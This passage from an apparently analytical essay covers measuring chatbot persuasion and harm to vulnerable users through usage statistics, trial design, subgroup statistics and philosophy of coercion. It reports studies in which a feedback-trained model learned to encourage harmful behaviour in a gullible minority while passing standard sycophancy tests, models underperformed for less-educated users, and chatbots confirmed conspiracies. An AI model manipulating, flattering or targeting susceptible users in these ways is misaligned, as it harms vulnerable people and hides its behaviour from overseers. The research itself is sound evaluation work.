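These rates have different denominators, so we can't compare them directly, and a rate of one conversation in 300 doesn't mean one person in 300. Someone who mentions suicide in 5 of her 50 messages in a week counts once among users and five times among messages. If those five messages fall in three conversations, she could count three times in a study that counts conversations, like Anthropic's.

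The rates are low, but they represent many people. Windows Central cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Based on that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed possible signs of suicidal planning.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused these states. Many people who call a crisis helpline are suicidal, but we don't conclude that helplines make people suicidal. To know the chatbot's effect, we would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without it. At a rate of 0.15%, 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI would record that same rate whether the chatbot had raised the number from 1,000 or lowered it from 1,700.

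Comparing ChatGPT users with the general population wouldn't solve the problem, because people in distress may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. The rate could also rise if the chatbot became better at getting people to talk about their troubles.

Multiplying the number of people in crisis by the model's failure rate on safety tests would also give a poor estimate of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The Star (2025) gives a smaller improvement of 39–52% over GPT-4o in evaluations by experts. Both figures describe what the model writes, not what happens to users. In an addendum to the system card for GPT-5 (the document that describes a model's safety tests), OpenAI also warns that its new mental health tests are deliberately difficult,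 so their error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The Anthropic study comes closer to measuring harm because some users described what had happened to them. Some had ended relationships or confronted people over conspiracies Claude had confirmed. Others regretted messages Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But a user who already believed that his neighbours were spying on him might have confronted them without a chatbot's encouragement.

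Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, because people may never return to tell the chatbot that its advice went badly, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them. However, rating errors could make the rates too high, since even a very accurate rater can produce many false alarms when the event is rare. Severe reality distortion potential was found in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged one in every 3,000 harmless conversations, about 500 of those 1,140 would be mistakes.

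Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" would count as agreeing with a human rating of "none", "mild" or "moderate". Agreement on the severe cases alone would be more informative.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users. The topic may explain part of this difference. Such potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development, and people in distress are presumably more likely to ask about relationships than about code. The ratings of vulnerability and distortion also overlap, because a chatbot can confirm a delusion only if the user has one, and the same model would probably rate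 that user as vulnerable.

The study can't explain changes over time either. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them, because the kinds of people who gave feedback may have changed too.

### Does a model treat vulnerable users differently?

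Researchers can also test the model's behaviour without human participants. They ask it the same questions many times and change only what they tell it about the user. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description of the user must be the cause. This direct comparison is possible because researchers can restart the same conversation with a model, which they can't do with a person.

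Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, applied this idea to users' education, English proficiency and country of origin. They tested three models on two sets of questions about factual accuracy and truthfulness. Undesirable behaviour, which included both poor information and refusals to answer, occurred disproportionately often with users who had less education or weaker English, or who came from outside the US.

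If these differences carry over to ordinary use, the people who receive more wrong answers may also be the least able to spot them. But wrong answers and refusals are not persuasion. To test for manipulation, researchers could present a sales chatbot with the same customer twice, mention in only one version that her husband died last month, and count how often the chatbot invents a deadline in each. This would measure only the chatbot's propensity to manipulate. To estimate harm, researchers would have to assume that the extra pressure works on real widows and that the model recognises real users' circumstances, which few people set out as neatly as a test prompt does.

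We could not infer much about other settings from one such test. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zaman and colleagues, who tested six models in six settings. How much a model manipulated in one setting was almost unrelated to how much it did so in another (the mean correlation was 0.055). A model that treated bereaved people fairly as a sales chatbot could still exploit them as a companion.

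Training can create such differences without anyone intending them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models that are now old, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained a model to earn approval from a second model, which played the users and gave each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

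In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most preferred sensible advice, but a minority, labeled "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Background descriptions contained clues to which group a user belonged to, portraying gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when no user was described as gullible. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved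 the model's scores on the standard tests.

All the users were simulated, partly because an experiment with real users could have been unethical. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to target a susceptible minority if that minority rewards it for harmful replies, but not whether real people do reward such replies.

Sharma and colleagues later found that, among Claude.ai conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and can serve as a reward in training. It sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher, although Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated therefore seems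 to exist in practice. But Sharma and colleagues did not show that any released model had learned to single out susceptible users, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

### Trials with harmless stakes

Records of use are the only method above that involves real vulnerable people, but they lack a control group. A trial can include both vulnerable people and a control group if participants risk losing very little.

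The trials by Akbulut and colleagues show how to make a harmless choice feel real. In the finance trials, participants believed that any bonus they invested would go through a replay of past market data, which could double or halve it. No replay took place, as the researchers explained in the debriefing. An internal review board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

Researchers could use a harmless choice to test whether a vulnerable group is easier to persuade. Suppose they recruit people who have recently lost a partner, along with people of similar age and income who have not. Everyone chooses between two gift vouchers of equal value, so nobody loses anything whichever they pick. Before choosing, a random half of each group talks to a chatbot that promotes one voucher, and the rest talk to a neutral one. If the persuasive chatbot raises the share who choose the promoted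 voucher by 30 percentage points among the bereaved and by 15 among the others, the bereaved are easier to persuade in this setting.

Low stakes limit what the result can show, as in the donation and investment trials, and they could also distort the comparison between the groups. Some people may go along with the chatbot because the choice doesn't matter to them. Others may resist it over a voucher but give in when they are frightened about money. Researchers could raise the stakes from 50p to £5 and see whether the gap between the groups changes.

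Consent is difficult too, because people who know that a chatbot will try to manipulate them are likely to be on their guard. Psychologists often compromise by telling participants that they will withhold some information until the end. With vulnerable participants, it would make sense to add further protections, such as asking a clinician to confirm that each person is well enough to take part and letting people withdraw their data after the debriefing.

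The debriefing also has to undo the persuasion. A comprehension quiz, like the one Akbulut and colleagues used, checks only whether participants understood the explanation. Someone can understand that a supplement was invented and still be more willing than before to take health advice from a chatbot. Asking the study's questions again after the debriefing and a few weeks later would show whether any of the influence remained.

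Researchers could also randomise protection instead of persuasion. For example, they could recruit lonely volunteers who already use a companion chatbot, give a random half of them a version with extra safeguards immediately and the rest the same version after three months, and compare the two groups just before the second half switch. If 6% of the people with the ordinary version had stopped seeing their friends, compared with 4% of those with the safer one, the safeguards would have prevented this for about two users in every hundred. Nobody would face more risk than they had already chosen to take. However, the trial would miss any harm that both versions cause.

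## What is lost by testing on average users, and what by testing on vulnerable ones?

Suppose a company has two chatbots and wants to release the less persuasive one. Model A moves 2% of people by 30 points on a 0–100 scale and everyone else by 3. Model B moves everyone by 4. Model A's average effect is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.54 points, so B appears more persuasive in a test on average users. In a test on the susceptible 2%, A appears more persuasive, by 30 points to 4. The company will release A if it relies on the first test and B if it relies on the second, even if it carries out both perfectly.

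### Aggregation rules

An aggregation rule turns many people's changes into one number. The average effect and the effect on the susceptible group are two such rules, and there are others:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change among everyone | 3.54 | 4 |
| Average change in the susceptible group | 30 | 4 |
| Share of people who move 10 points or more | 2% | 0% |
| Average change among the tenth of people who move most | 8.4 | 4 |
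| Average change, with the susceptible group's movement counted five times | 5.94 | 4.32 |

Model B looks worse only on the plain average. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proposes a version of the fourth rule for policies that help people on average but may hurt a minority. This version measures the average effect on the worst-affected 10%, or any other share. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) also estimates limits on how badly a policy treats the worst-affected part of a population. The result depends on the share chosen. For model A, the average effect is 30 points among the 2% who move most, 8.4 among the top 10% and 3.54 among everyone.

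The last rule takes into account that the same movement may do more harm to some people than to others. The factor of five is arbitrary, but A becomes the more harmful model once a point of movement does a susceptible person more than about 1.9 times as much harm as it does anyone else. The company therefore needs an estimate of relative harm to choose between the models, which a persuasion trial does not provide.

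### The sample a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (its significance level). For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²*

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial needs about 613 people per group, or 1,226 altogether, to detect an effect of 4 points.

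To detect the same effect within a group that makes up 2% of the population, the researchers need 1,226 members of that group, which requires a representative sample of about 61,000 people. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first ratings reduces the required sample by 64%, but only to about 22,000 people.

Detecting an effect takes far fewer participants when a group is highly susceptible than when it is only modestly so. Model A moves its susceptible group by 30 points, which about 11 people per group would be enough to detect. A representative sample of roughly 1,100 could therefore be enough if the researchers knew which participants to look at.

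Ranking the two models by their averages would be harder than ranking them by their effects on the susceptible group. The averages differ by 0.46 points, which would take about 46,000 people per model to detect, so most trials would show no significant difference between A and B. In the susceptible group, the models differ by 26 points, which would take only about 15 people per model to detect.

### Comparing two subgroups

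Measuring the difference between the effects on two groups, called an interaction, takes more people than measuring a single effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, explains why.

Suppose half of *N* participants talk to a persuasive chatbot and half to a neutral one. Each half's average has a variance of SD² / (*N*/2). The variances add up when we subtract one average from the other, so the standard error of the effect (its typical sampling error) is:

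*√(SD²/(N/2) + SD²/(N/2)) = 2 × SD / √N*

Now suppose that the participants are also half old and half young. The researchers calculate the effect in each age group and subtract one from the other. This involves four averages, each based on *N*/4 people, so the standard error is:

*√(4 × SD²/(N/4)) = 4 × SD / √N*

The standard error of the difference in effect between two equally large age groups is twice that of the average effect. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many people. A trial that needs 1,226 people to detect an average effect of 4 points therefore needs about 4,900 to detect a 4-point difference between the age groups. Detecting a 2-point difference requires halving the standard error again, which takes 16 times the original sample, or about 19,600 people.

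The figure of 16 applies when the difference between the groups is half the average effect. In the post's example, the average effect is 20 points. If one group moves by 25 points and the other by 15, detecting the difference takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the average effect. If they move by 30 and 10, it takes four times the sample, and if they move by 40 and 0, it takes no more people than detecting the average effect.

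The calculation also assumes that the groups are the same size. For groups of any size, detecting a difference between them as large as the average effect takes 1 / (*p* × (1 − *p*)) times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, where *p* is the smaller group's share of participants. The sample must be 4 times as large for an even split and 51 times as large when the smaller group is 2% of participants.

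Researchers who ignore this can get badly exaggerated results. A trial with 80% power to detect an average effect has only 10% power to detect a difference between groups that is half as large. According to the post, the statistically significant differences in such a trial will be, on average, more than three times too large. In the example with 1,226 people, a true difference of 2 points between old and young would usually go undetected, and the significant estimates would average about 7 points.

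### Searching for the worst subgroup

Researchers who search through many subgroups will usually find one that looks vulnerable. Suppose they divide 5,600 people into 20 equal groups, and the chatbot moves every group by exactly 4 points. Each group's estimate has a standard error of about 3 points. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 9.6 points, so a researcher who reports only that group will claim that it is more than twice as susceptible as the rest.

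Researchers can also do this search without planning to. The blog Data Colada describes a hypothetical researcher who is disappointed by a p-value of 0.14, splits the sample by the age of participants' fathers and gets 0.048. According to the blog, this kind of search is probably the most common reason why so many published studies have found interactions.

Its second explanation is an error of reasoning, which is to conclude that a chatbot works only on one group because its effect is statistically significant only there. Suppose the effect is 6 points among older people, with a 95% interval of 1 to 11, and 4 points among younger people, with an interval of −1 to 9. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points, with an interval of about −5 to 9, which gives no reason to think that age matters.

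Some methods make the search more systematic. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI model argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The researchers combined four studies and used a causal forest, an algorithm that looks for combinations of characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. They rightly labelled this analysis exploratory.

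The studies had no control group without persuasion, so the forest compared people the AI had pushed towards the conspiracy with people it had pushed away from it. Someone who would move 10 points in either direction gets the same score as someone who would move 20 points towards the conspiracy and none away from it, but only the second is especially easy to mislead. The researchers therefore also modelled each direction separately.

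### Arguments for judging by the average

The average effect is the natural measure when the harm depends on a total. An election authority, for example, may care mainly about how far a chatbot shifts public opinion overall, which is the average effect multiplied by the number of people who talk to it. Researchers who measure the average also don't have to decide who counts as vulnerable, so they have less room to pick a convenient group after seeing the results.

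However, many harms do not depend on the total change in users' opinions. If a chatbot persuades 20,000 of its million users to stop taking a medicine they need, those users are harmed even if the other 980,000 hardly change their minds. A persuader may also choose whom to talk to. A fraudster who can find the most susceptible 2% has no reason to care about the average user, and the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to treat such a minority differently without anyone telling it to.

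An average effect can be close to zero because positive and negative effects cancel out. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of social media use and momentary well-being in adolescents. The association was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. An average across all the adolescents would have concealed these differences, though the finding does not prove that social media caused them.

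### Arguments for judging by the most vulnerable

By testing on vulnerable people, researchers look for harm where it is likely to be greatest. A model that cannot persuade the most susceptible people should have even less influence over everyone else, but only if the researchers chose the right group and the same people are susceptible to every model. Model B looks much safer than A in a test on the susceptible 2%, yet it moves the other 98% further.

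Results from a selected group don't generalise to the population either. Model A's 30-point effect would be more than eight times too large as an estimate for all adults. The effect may not even generalise to other members of the same group. Researchers who recruit bereaved people through a counselling service, for example, will miss those who never asked for help.

A standard based on vulnerable people has to specify how small or unusual a group can be and still count, because there is no obvious point at which to stop looking for a more susceptible one. The most susceptible 2% includes a more susceptible 0.2%, and eventually a single person who will believe almost anything. A company that had to make every answer safe for that person could provide hardly any answers.

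The most serious drawback of a limit based on vulnerable users is that it can rule out outputs that help most people. Suppose a chatbot gives a million patients accurate information about a drug's side effects. As a result, 100,000 correct a dangerous dose, but 2,000 very anxious patients stop taking the drug even though they need it. Under a limit based on the anxious patients, the chatbot couldn't give the information to anyone. The company could instead have the chatbot inform anxious patients more carefully, but it would need a way to recognise them, and the questionnaires tested so far don't identify susceptible people reliably.

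Influence can be good for vulnerable people too. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. A test that counted every change as harm would count this improvement as a failure.

The argument is against setting the limit by how far the most susceptible people move, without considering what happens to them or to anyone else. It does not imply that a company should accept any harm to a minority, however severe, if enough other people benefit. If the 2,000 patients were likely to die, most of us would want the chatbot to act differently.

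### People who follow the AI alone

A study of news stories shows how much the two standards can differ in practice. Some social media platforms label stories with an AI system's prediction of whether they are true. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment to estimate how much weight people give these labels, known as AI credibility indicators.

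The experiment had 480 sequences of 11 participants. Each participant judged whether a story was real or fake, saw earlier participants' verdicts and then gave a final verdict. In a third of the sequences, participants also saw the AI's prediction after their first judgement. The researchers used these sequences to compare the prediction's influence with that of the participant's own first impression.

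On average, people gave the AI's prediction 0.49 times as much weight as their own impression (95% interval 0.33 to 0.67). A person with this average weighting and no other information would keep their own view when the AI disagreed. From the average alone, we would conclude that people discount the AI.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allowed for several types of participant. About 46% of participants belonged to a type that gave the AI about 0.3 times as much weight as their own impression. Another 20% belonged to a type that gave it about 1.8 times as much, enough to follow the AI against their own judgement. The model could not clearly classify the other 34%.

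A limit based on the most susceptible users might rule out the label because a fifth of people let it override their own judgement. But the AI was right about 75% of the stories, while people's first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing. On these stories, always following the AI would have worked much better than ignoring it.

The AI's label made groups less accurate when it was wrong. Without a label, the majority in a sequence reached the right verdict about 54% of the time. When participants saw a label after their first judgement, the majority was right 70.8% of the time if the AI was right, but only 37.5% if it was wrong. Because the AI was right three times out of four, overall accuracy still rose to about 62%.

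Following a less accurate AI would be a bad habit. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, each person's own impression was right 70% of the time and the AI only 55%. When people gave the AI too much weight, the share of groups that settled on the truth fell from about 77% to 55%.

The 20% is a rough estimate from one experiment with one set of news stories, and the researchers say their analysis is not "a definitive population-level test". The types are also based on how people responded to the AI, and the study identifies no characteristic, such as age, that a platform could use to recognise the followers in advance.

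### Designs that measure both

Researchers can measure the average effect and the effect on a vulnerable group in the same trial without recruiting 61,000 people. The simplest way is to oversample the group, which means recruiting more of its members than a representative sample would contain. A trial with 1,226 members of the 2% group and 1,226 other people would have enough power to detect a 4-point effect in each.

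The researchers then have to reweight the results to match the population. For model A, the correct, weighted average is 3.54 points, while the unweighted average of the two groups would be 16.5. To detect a 4-point difference between the two groups, they would have to double the sample to about 4,900.

Reweighting works only if the researchers know how common the group is. If it makes up 4% of the population rather than 2%, model A's average effect is 4.08 points and A overtakes B. The researchers also need to be able to identify the group's members before the trial, which is easier for people over 70 than for people who are unusually trusting.

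Preregistration guards against false alarms. Researchers publish a list of the subgroups they will compare before they see the results, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with 14 characteristics, so nobody can invent a subgroup afterwards. But preregistration does not make the subgroups any larger, and a short list can miss a group that nobody thought of. Researchers can still look for such groups in the data, provided they treat any result as a hypothesis and test it on new participants.

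Hierarchical models make estimates for small groups less erratic by pulling each one towards the overall average. How far depends on how noisy the estimate is and how much the true effects vary between groups. In a simple version, the weight on the group's own result is:

*weight = variance between groups / (variance between groups + standard error²)*

In the earlier example of 20 groups, the highest estimate averaged 9.6 points, although the true effect was 4 points in every group. If the researchers assume that the true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2 points, the weight is 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31. The estimate then falls to about 5.7 points, much closer to the true 4. The 16-times rule doesn't directly apply to such estimates.

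But the same method can hide a group that really is different. A representative trial of model A with 2,000 participants would include about 40 members of the susceptible group. Even if they moved by the full 30 points, their result would get a weight of only 0.06 under the same assumption because the group is so small, and the group's estimated effect would be about 5 points. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a statistical model that allows for a few extreme groups, or by estimating a suspected vulnerable group separately.

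Whatever design they use, researchers can report the average effect beside the effect on the worst-affected subgroup. Model A would then have an average effect of 3.54 and a subgroup effect of 30, while model B would have 4 for both, so anyone choosing between them could see the trade-off. Researchers should either pick the worst-affected subgroup from a preregistered list and correct for the number of groups, or identify it in one half of the data and estimate its effect in the other half. Otherwise, they will usually overestimate the effect on that subgroup.

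I think reporting both numbers is the best default, because it takes little effort and doesn't commit the reader to either standard. It won't settle what to do when the two conflict, but a single number would hide the conflict.

### Why researchers can't find the most affected people afterwards

All these designs depend on knowing which group to examine. If the 2% whom model A moves by 30 points share no recorded trait, researchers can't find them by looking at who moved furthest in the trial, because the change in a person's rating is not the same as the effect of the persuasion on that person.

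A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. With enough participants, researchers can learn the exact distribution of ratings in the persuaded group and in the control group, but not which rating in one group corresponds to which in the other. The distribution of individual effects depends on that pairing, and many pairings fit the same data. Statisticians therefore say that the distribution of individual effects is not identified without further assumptions.

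We can adapt a mathematical example from Kallus to persuasion. Suppose ratings in the persuaded and control groups each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25, and the average is 4 points higher in the persuaded group. If people's ratings with and without persuasion are perfectly correlated, everyone moves by 4 points. If the correlation is 0.9, the 10% of people who move most shift by about 24 points on average. If it is 0.5, they shift by about 48. The trial's results would look the same in all three cases.

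When the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, researchers can at least set limits on how many people were affected for the worse. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) works out the narrowest limits the data allow. Suppose people have to choose between a good savings account and a bad one, and 50% choose the good one whether or not they talk to a chatbot. The chatbot may have changed nobody's choice, or it may have talked half the people into the bad account and the other half into the good one, so the share harmed could be anything from 0% to 50%.

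Information about the participants narrows the range. Suppose half of them have investing experience. The chatbot raises the share who choose the good account from 80% to 90% among experienced people, and lowers it from 20% to 10% among inexperienced people. The overall average is still 50%, but we now know that the chatbot led at least 10% of the inexperienced people, or 5% of everyone, to a worse choice.

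We can also calculate an upper limit. At most 10% of the experienced people could have been harmed, because only 10% chose the bad account after talking to the chatbot. At most 20% of the inexperienced people could have been harmed, because only 20% would have chosen the good account without it. The share harmed overall is therefore between 5% and 15%. These limits assume a very large trial, and a real one would add sampling error.

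A subgroup's average can hide harm to individuals, just as a whole population's average can. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the example of a drug that benefits 80% of a subgroup and harms the other 20%. The average effect is positive, so a doctor who relied on it would give the drug to everyone in the subgroup. Assumptions about how strongly a person's outcomes with and without the drug are related would further narrow the estimated range for the share of people harmed, but no one can check those assumptions from the trial data.

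Repeated measurement comes closest to revealing individual effects. If each person has several persuasive conversations and several neutral ones, researchers can estimate how much that person's views typically shift. Lu and colleagues could distinguish types of participant partly because each participant judged more than one story.

The estimates for individuals would still be noisy. Suppose everyone has five conversations of each kind, and single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The standard error of each person's effect is then about 9.5 points. If researchers tested model A this way and selected everyone who appeared to move by more than 20 points, about two thirds of them would be ordinary people whose true shift was 3 points.

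Repetition also assumes people respond the same way each time, but they may learn from earlier conversations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants found out the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right, and only 21% of the time if it was always wrong.

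Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that was always right. So someone who resists persuasion in the fifth conversation may have been easy to persuade in the first, and an average over all five would describe neither response well.

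## Can it be measured whether a person could have resisted?

Even if researchers knew exactly how much a chatbot had persuaded each person, they would not know who had been unable to resist and who had not tried. Several definitions of coercion and manipulation depend on this difference, but no test can measure it directly.

### Where irresistibility enters the definitions

Philosophers became interested in resistibility largely because of medical consent. In their 1986 book chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define informed consent as an intentional authorisation given with substantial understanding and in "substantial absence of control by others".

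Elsewhere in the book, they explain what such control involves. A person coerces someone by intentionally influencing them with a threat that is severe, credible and irresistible. Manipulation can also take away a person's control without being irresistible, as long as they cannot resist it reasonably easily.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example that Faden and Beauchamp wrote with Nancy King. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it, but she agrees because she is intimidated. Refusing would have been awkward and hard, but not overwhelmingly difficult.

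Examples like this support the pressure account of manipulation. On this account, manipulation exerts more pressure than rational persuasion, which exerts none, and less than coercion. For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, manipulation becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that we could not reasonably expect any rational person to refuse. Most writers who use the account, including Marcia Baron and Allen Wood, apply it only to some kinds of manipulation, since a trick can succeed without pressure.

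Philosophers also disagree about whether being unable to resist is a mark of coercion or of manipulation. For Faden and Beauchamp, irresistibility distinguishes coercion from lesser pressure. Joel Rudinow counts pressure as manipulation only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness they believe will leave the target unable to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of coercion uses the word in a narrow sense that excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. In that sense, a chatbot does not coerce a dependent user by sulking, even if the user finds it unbearable.

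Kenton and colleagues avoided the question of whether a person could have resisted in their 2021 definition for language agents. Their pressure condition requires only that the person faces a penalty from the agent for not doing what it says and responds because of that penalty. They did not require intent either, unlike Faden and Beauchamp, whose definition of coercion is awkward to apply to software for that reason.

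This makes the condition much easier to check. Researchers can see in a transcript whether a chatbot threatened to end the conversation unless the user subscribed. They can then estimate how many users subscribed because of the threat by comparing them with a control group that received the same request without it. But the definition also covers consequences that almost anyone could ignore, so it doesn't distinguish serious threats from weak ones.

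### A particular person or a reasonable one?

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a recently widowed accountant of 75 that it will stop talking to her unless she pays for a subscription. Most people would close the app, but she has spoken to nobody else for a week, and she pays. The threat may have been irresistible for her but not for people in general.

Faden and Beauchamp argue that whether a threat is resistible depends on how the particular person responds to it, but they decline to suggest how anyone could measure this. Because they have no test for the individual, they recommend that policy rely on evidence and predictions about how most people would respond.

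Kligman and Culver's standard is what we could expect of any rational person, so applying it also doesn't require examining the accountant's mind. But it gives the wrong answer about her if she really was unable to refuse.

A compromise is to ask about a reasonable person in the same position. Bioethics Today's *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment* discusses a proposal of this kind. In its example, a psychiatrist mentions a patient's reluctance to attend group therapy and her application to an assisted living facility in the same conversation. The patient might take this as a threat to the application. The proposed test is what a "reasonable" patient might infer, rather than what this patient feels.

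The article then discusses how far patients in different circumstances could reasonably reach different conclusions. This is a serious problem for the compromise. A reasonable adult would ignore the accountant's chatbot. A reasonable widow might hesitate, and a reasonable widow with nobody else to talk to might pay. Each detail we add makes the imagined person more like the accountant, until we are asking only about her.

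Calling an influence "irresistible" also involves a moral judgement that measurement cannot supply. A bank clerk facing an armed robber is physically able to keep the safe shut, but we say she had no choice because nobody should have to risk being shot over a bank's money. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer interprets "I had no choice" as a claim that the speaker was entitled to give in. Two people could agree about how frightened the clerk was and how many other clerks would have opened the safe, and still disagree about whether she was entitled to open it.

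### "Did not resist" and "could not resist"

Suppose three people sign a petition after a chatbot repeatedly urges them to. The first is convinced. The second is not, but signs to end the conversation. The third badly wants to refuse but cannot bring himself to. A trial that counts only signatures would record the same result for all three.

Researchers might be able to identify the first person by asking what he now believes. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* makes a similar distinction between authorising a treatment and merely submitting to a doctor's orders. The second and third people are much harder to tell apart, because they differ in what would have happened if they had tried harder to refuse, which neither did.

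Criminal courts have faced the same problem when defendants claimed that a mental disorder had given them an irresistible impulse. In *Regina v Byrne* (1960), an English case about diminished responsibility, Lord Parker said that the step from not resisting an impulse to being unable to resist it was "incapable of scientific proof". He added that there was no scientific way to measure how difficult an abnormal person found it to control his impulses, so juries would have to approach the question with common sense.

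Some courts asked whether the defendant would have committed the crime with a policeman at his elbow. If not, they took the impulse to be resistible. The test is sensible, because someone who can stop himself when the consequences are serious enough seems to have some control. But nobody can repeat the crime with a policeman present, so the court has to guess.

Even a correct guess might not show whether the person could have resisted. The policeman's presence could give a man self-control that he lacks when alone. Conversely, someone who would have gone ahead in front of a policeman may have been able to stop. A political assassin, for example, may not mind being arrested.

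The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 636 Insanity Prior Law* gives the insanity test that several federal courts had used. A defendant was not responsible if, because of a mental disease or defect, he lacked substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform to the law. In *United States v. Lyons* (1984), the Fifth Circuit removed the second part, so the test no longer covered whether a defendant could control himself.

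According to LexPlug's summary of *United States v. Lyons*, the court's reason was that psychiatry had no sufficient scientific basis for distinguishing an irresistible impulse from one that a person had merely not resisted. The court also thought that the test invited fabrication, confused juries and gave prosecutors an almost impossible burden of proof. Lyons won a new trial because his evidence that drug addiction had damaged his brain was still relevant to whether he could tell that his conduct was wrong.

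The decision also had a political background. *United States v. Lyons*, Mossman's article on the ruling, describes the outrage that followed the 1982 insanity acquittal of John Hinckley Jr., who had shot President Reagan. The court's new definition matched recent recommendations from the American Bar Association and the American Psychiatric Association.

These cases concerned disordered impulses, not outside persuasion, and psychiatry has advanced since 1984. But better instruments would not remove the basic obstacle, which is that researchers have no independent way to tell people who were unable to resist from people who were able but unwilling. They would need to test a brain scan or questionnaire on both groups to check whether it detects inability.

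### Asking people how it felt

Researchers can ask people whether they felt able to refuse. Psychiatric researchers use the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale to ask hospital patients whether going into hospital was their own idea and whether they felt they had influence, control, choice and freedom. Communication researchers use a short "threat to freedom" scale by James Dillard and Lijiang Shen to ask people how far a message tried to pressure them, manipulate them or make a decision for them. Either scale could be adapted for people who have just talked to a chatbot.

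The answers would be worth having, because feeling bullied by a chatbot is unpleasant even for someone who refuses to comply. However, these scales can err in both directions as measures of whether a person could have resisted. People often push back when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom, which psychologists call reactance, so the highest scores may come from people who resisted.

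Low scores do not show that people could have resisted either, because people do not feel pressured by influence they do not notice. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, most people whose assistant had a hidden goal described it afterwards as helpful, so they would presumably have reported little coercion. People may also give the answer that suits them, for example by saying they had no choice about a donation they regret, or by denying that anyone influenced them because they pride themselves on their independence.

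Another problem with asking people "How much did this conversation change your mind?" is that they often don't know what caused their opinions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position.

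People also tend to think that others are easier to influence than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. It could bias judgements of whether other people could have resisted. A researcher who is sure he would have closed the app may conclude too quickly that the accountant could not have, or may fail to imagine how hard it was for her.

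#### A study of repeated conversations

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) asked about felt influence and conviction separately. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each person discussed either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics in all four conversations. After each one, they rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

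People who rated their initial arguments highly after the first conversation rarely gave them a low rating later, yet many participants reported that the conversations had changed their views considerably. Carrillo and colleagues therefore interpret these reports as a sign that participants felt influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change in belief.

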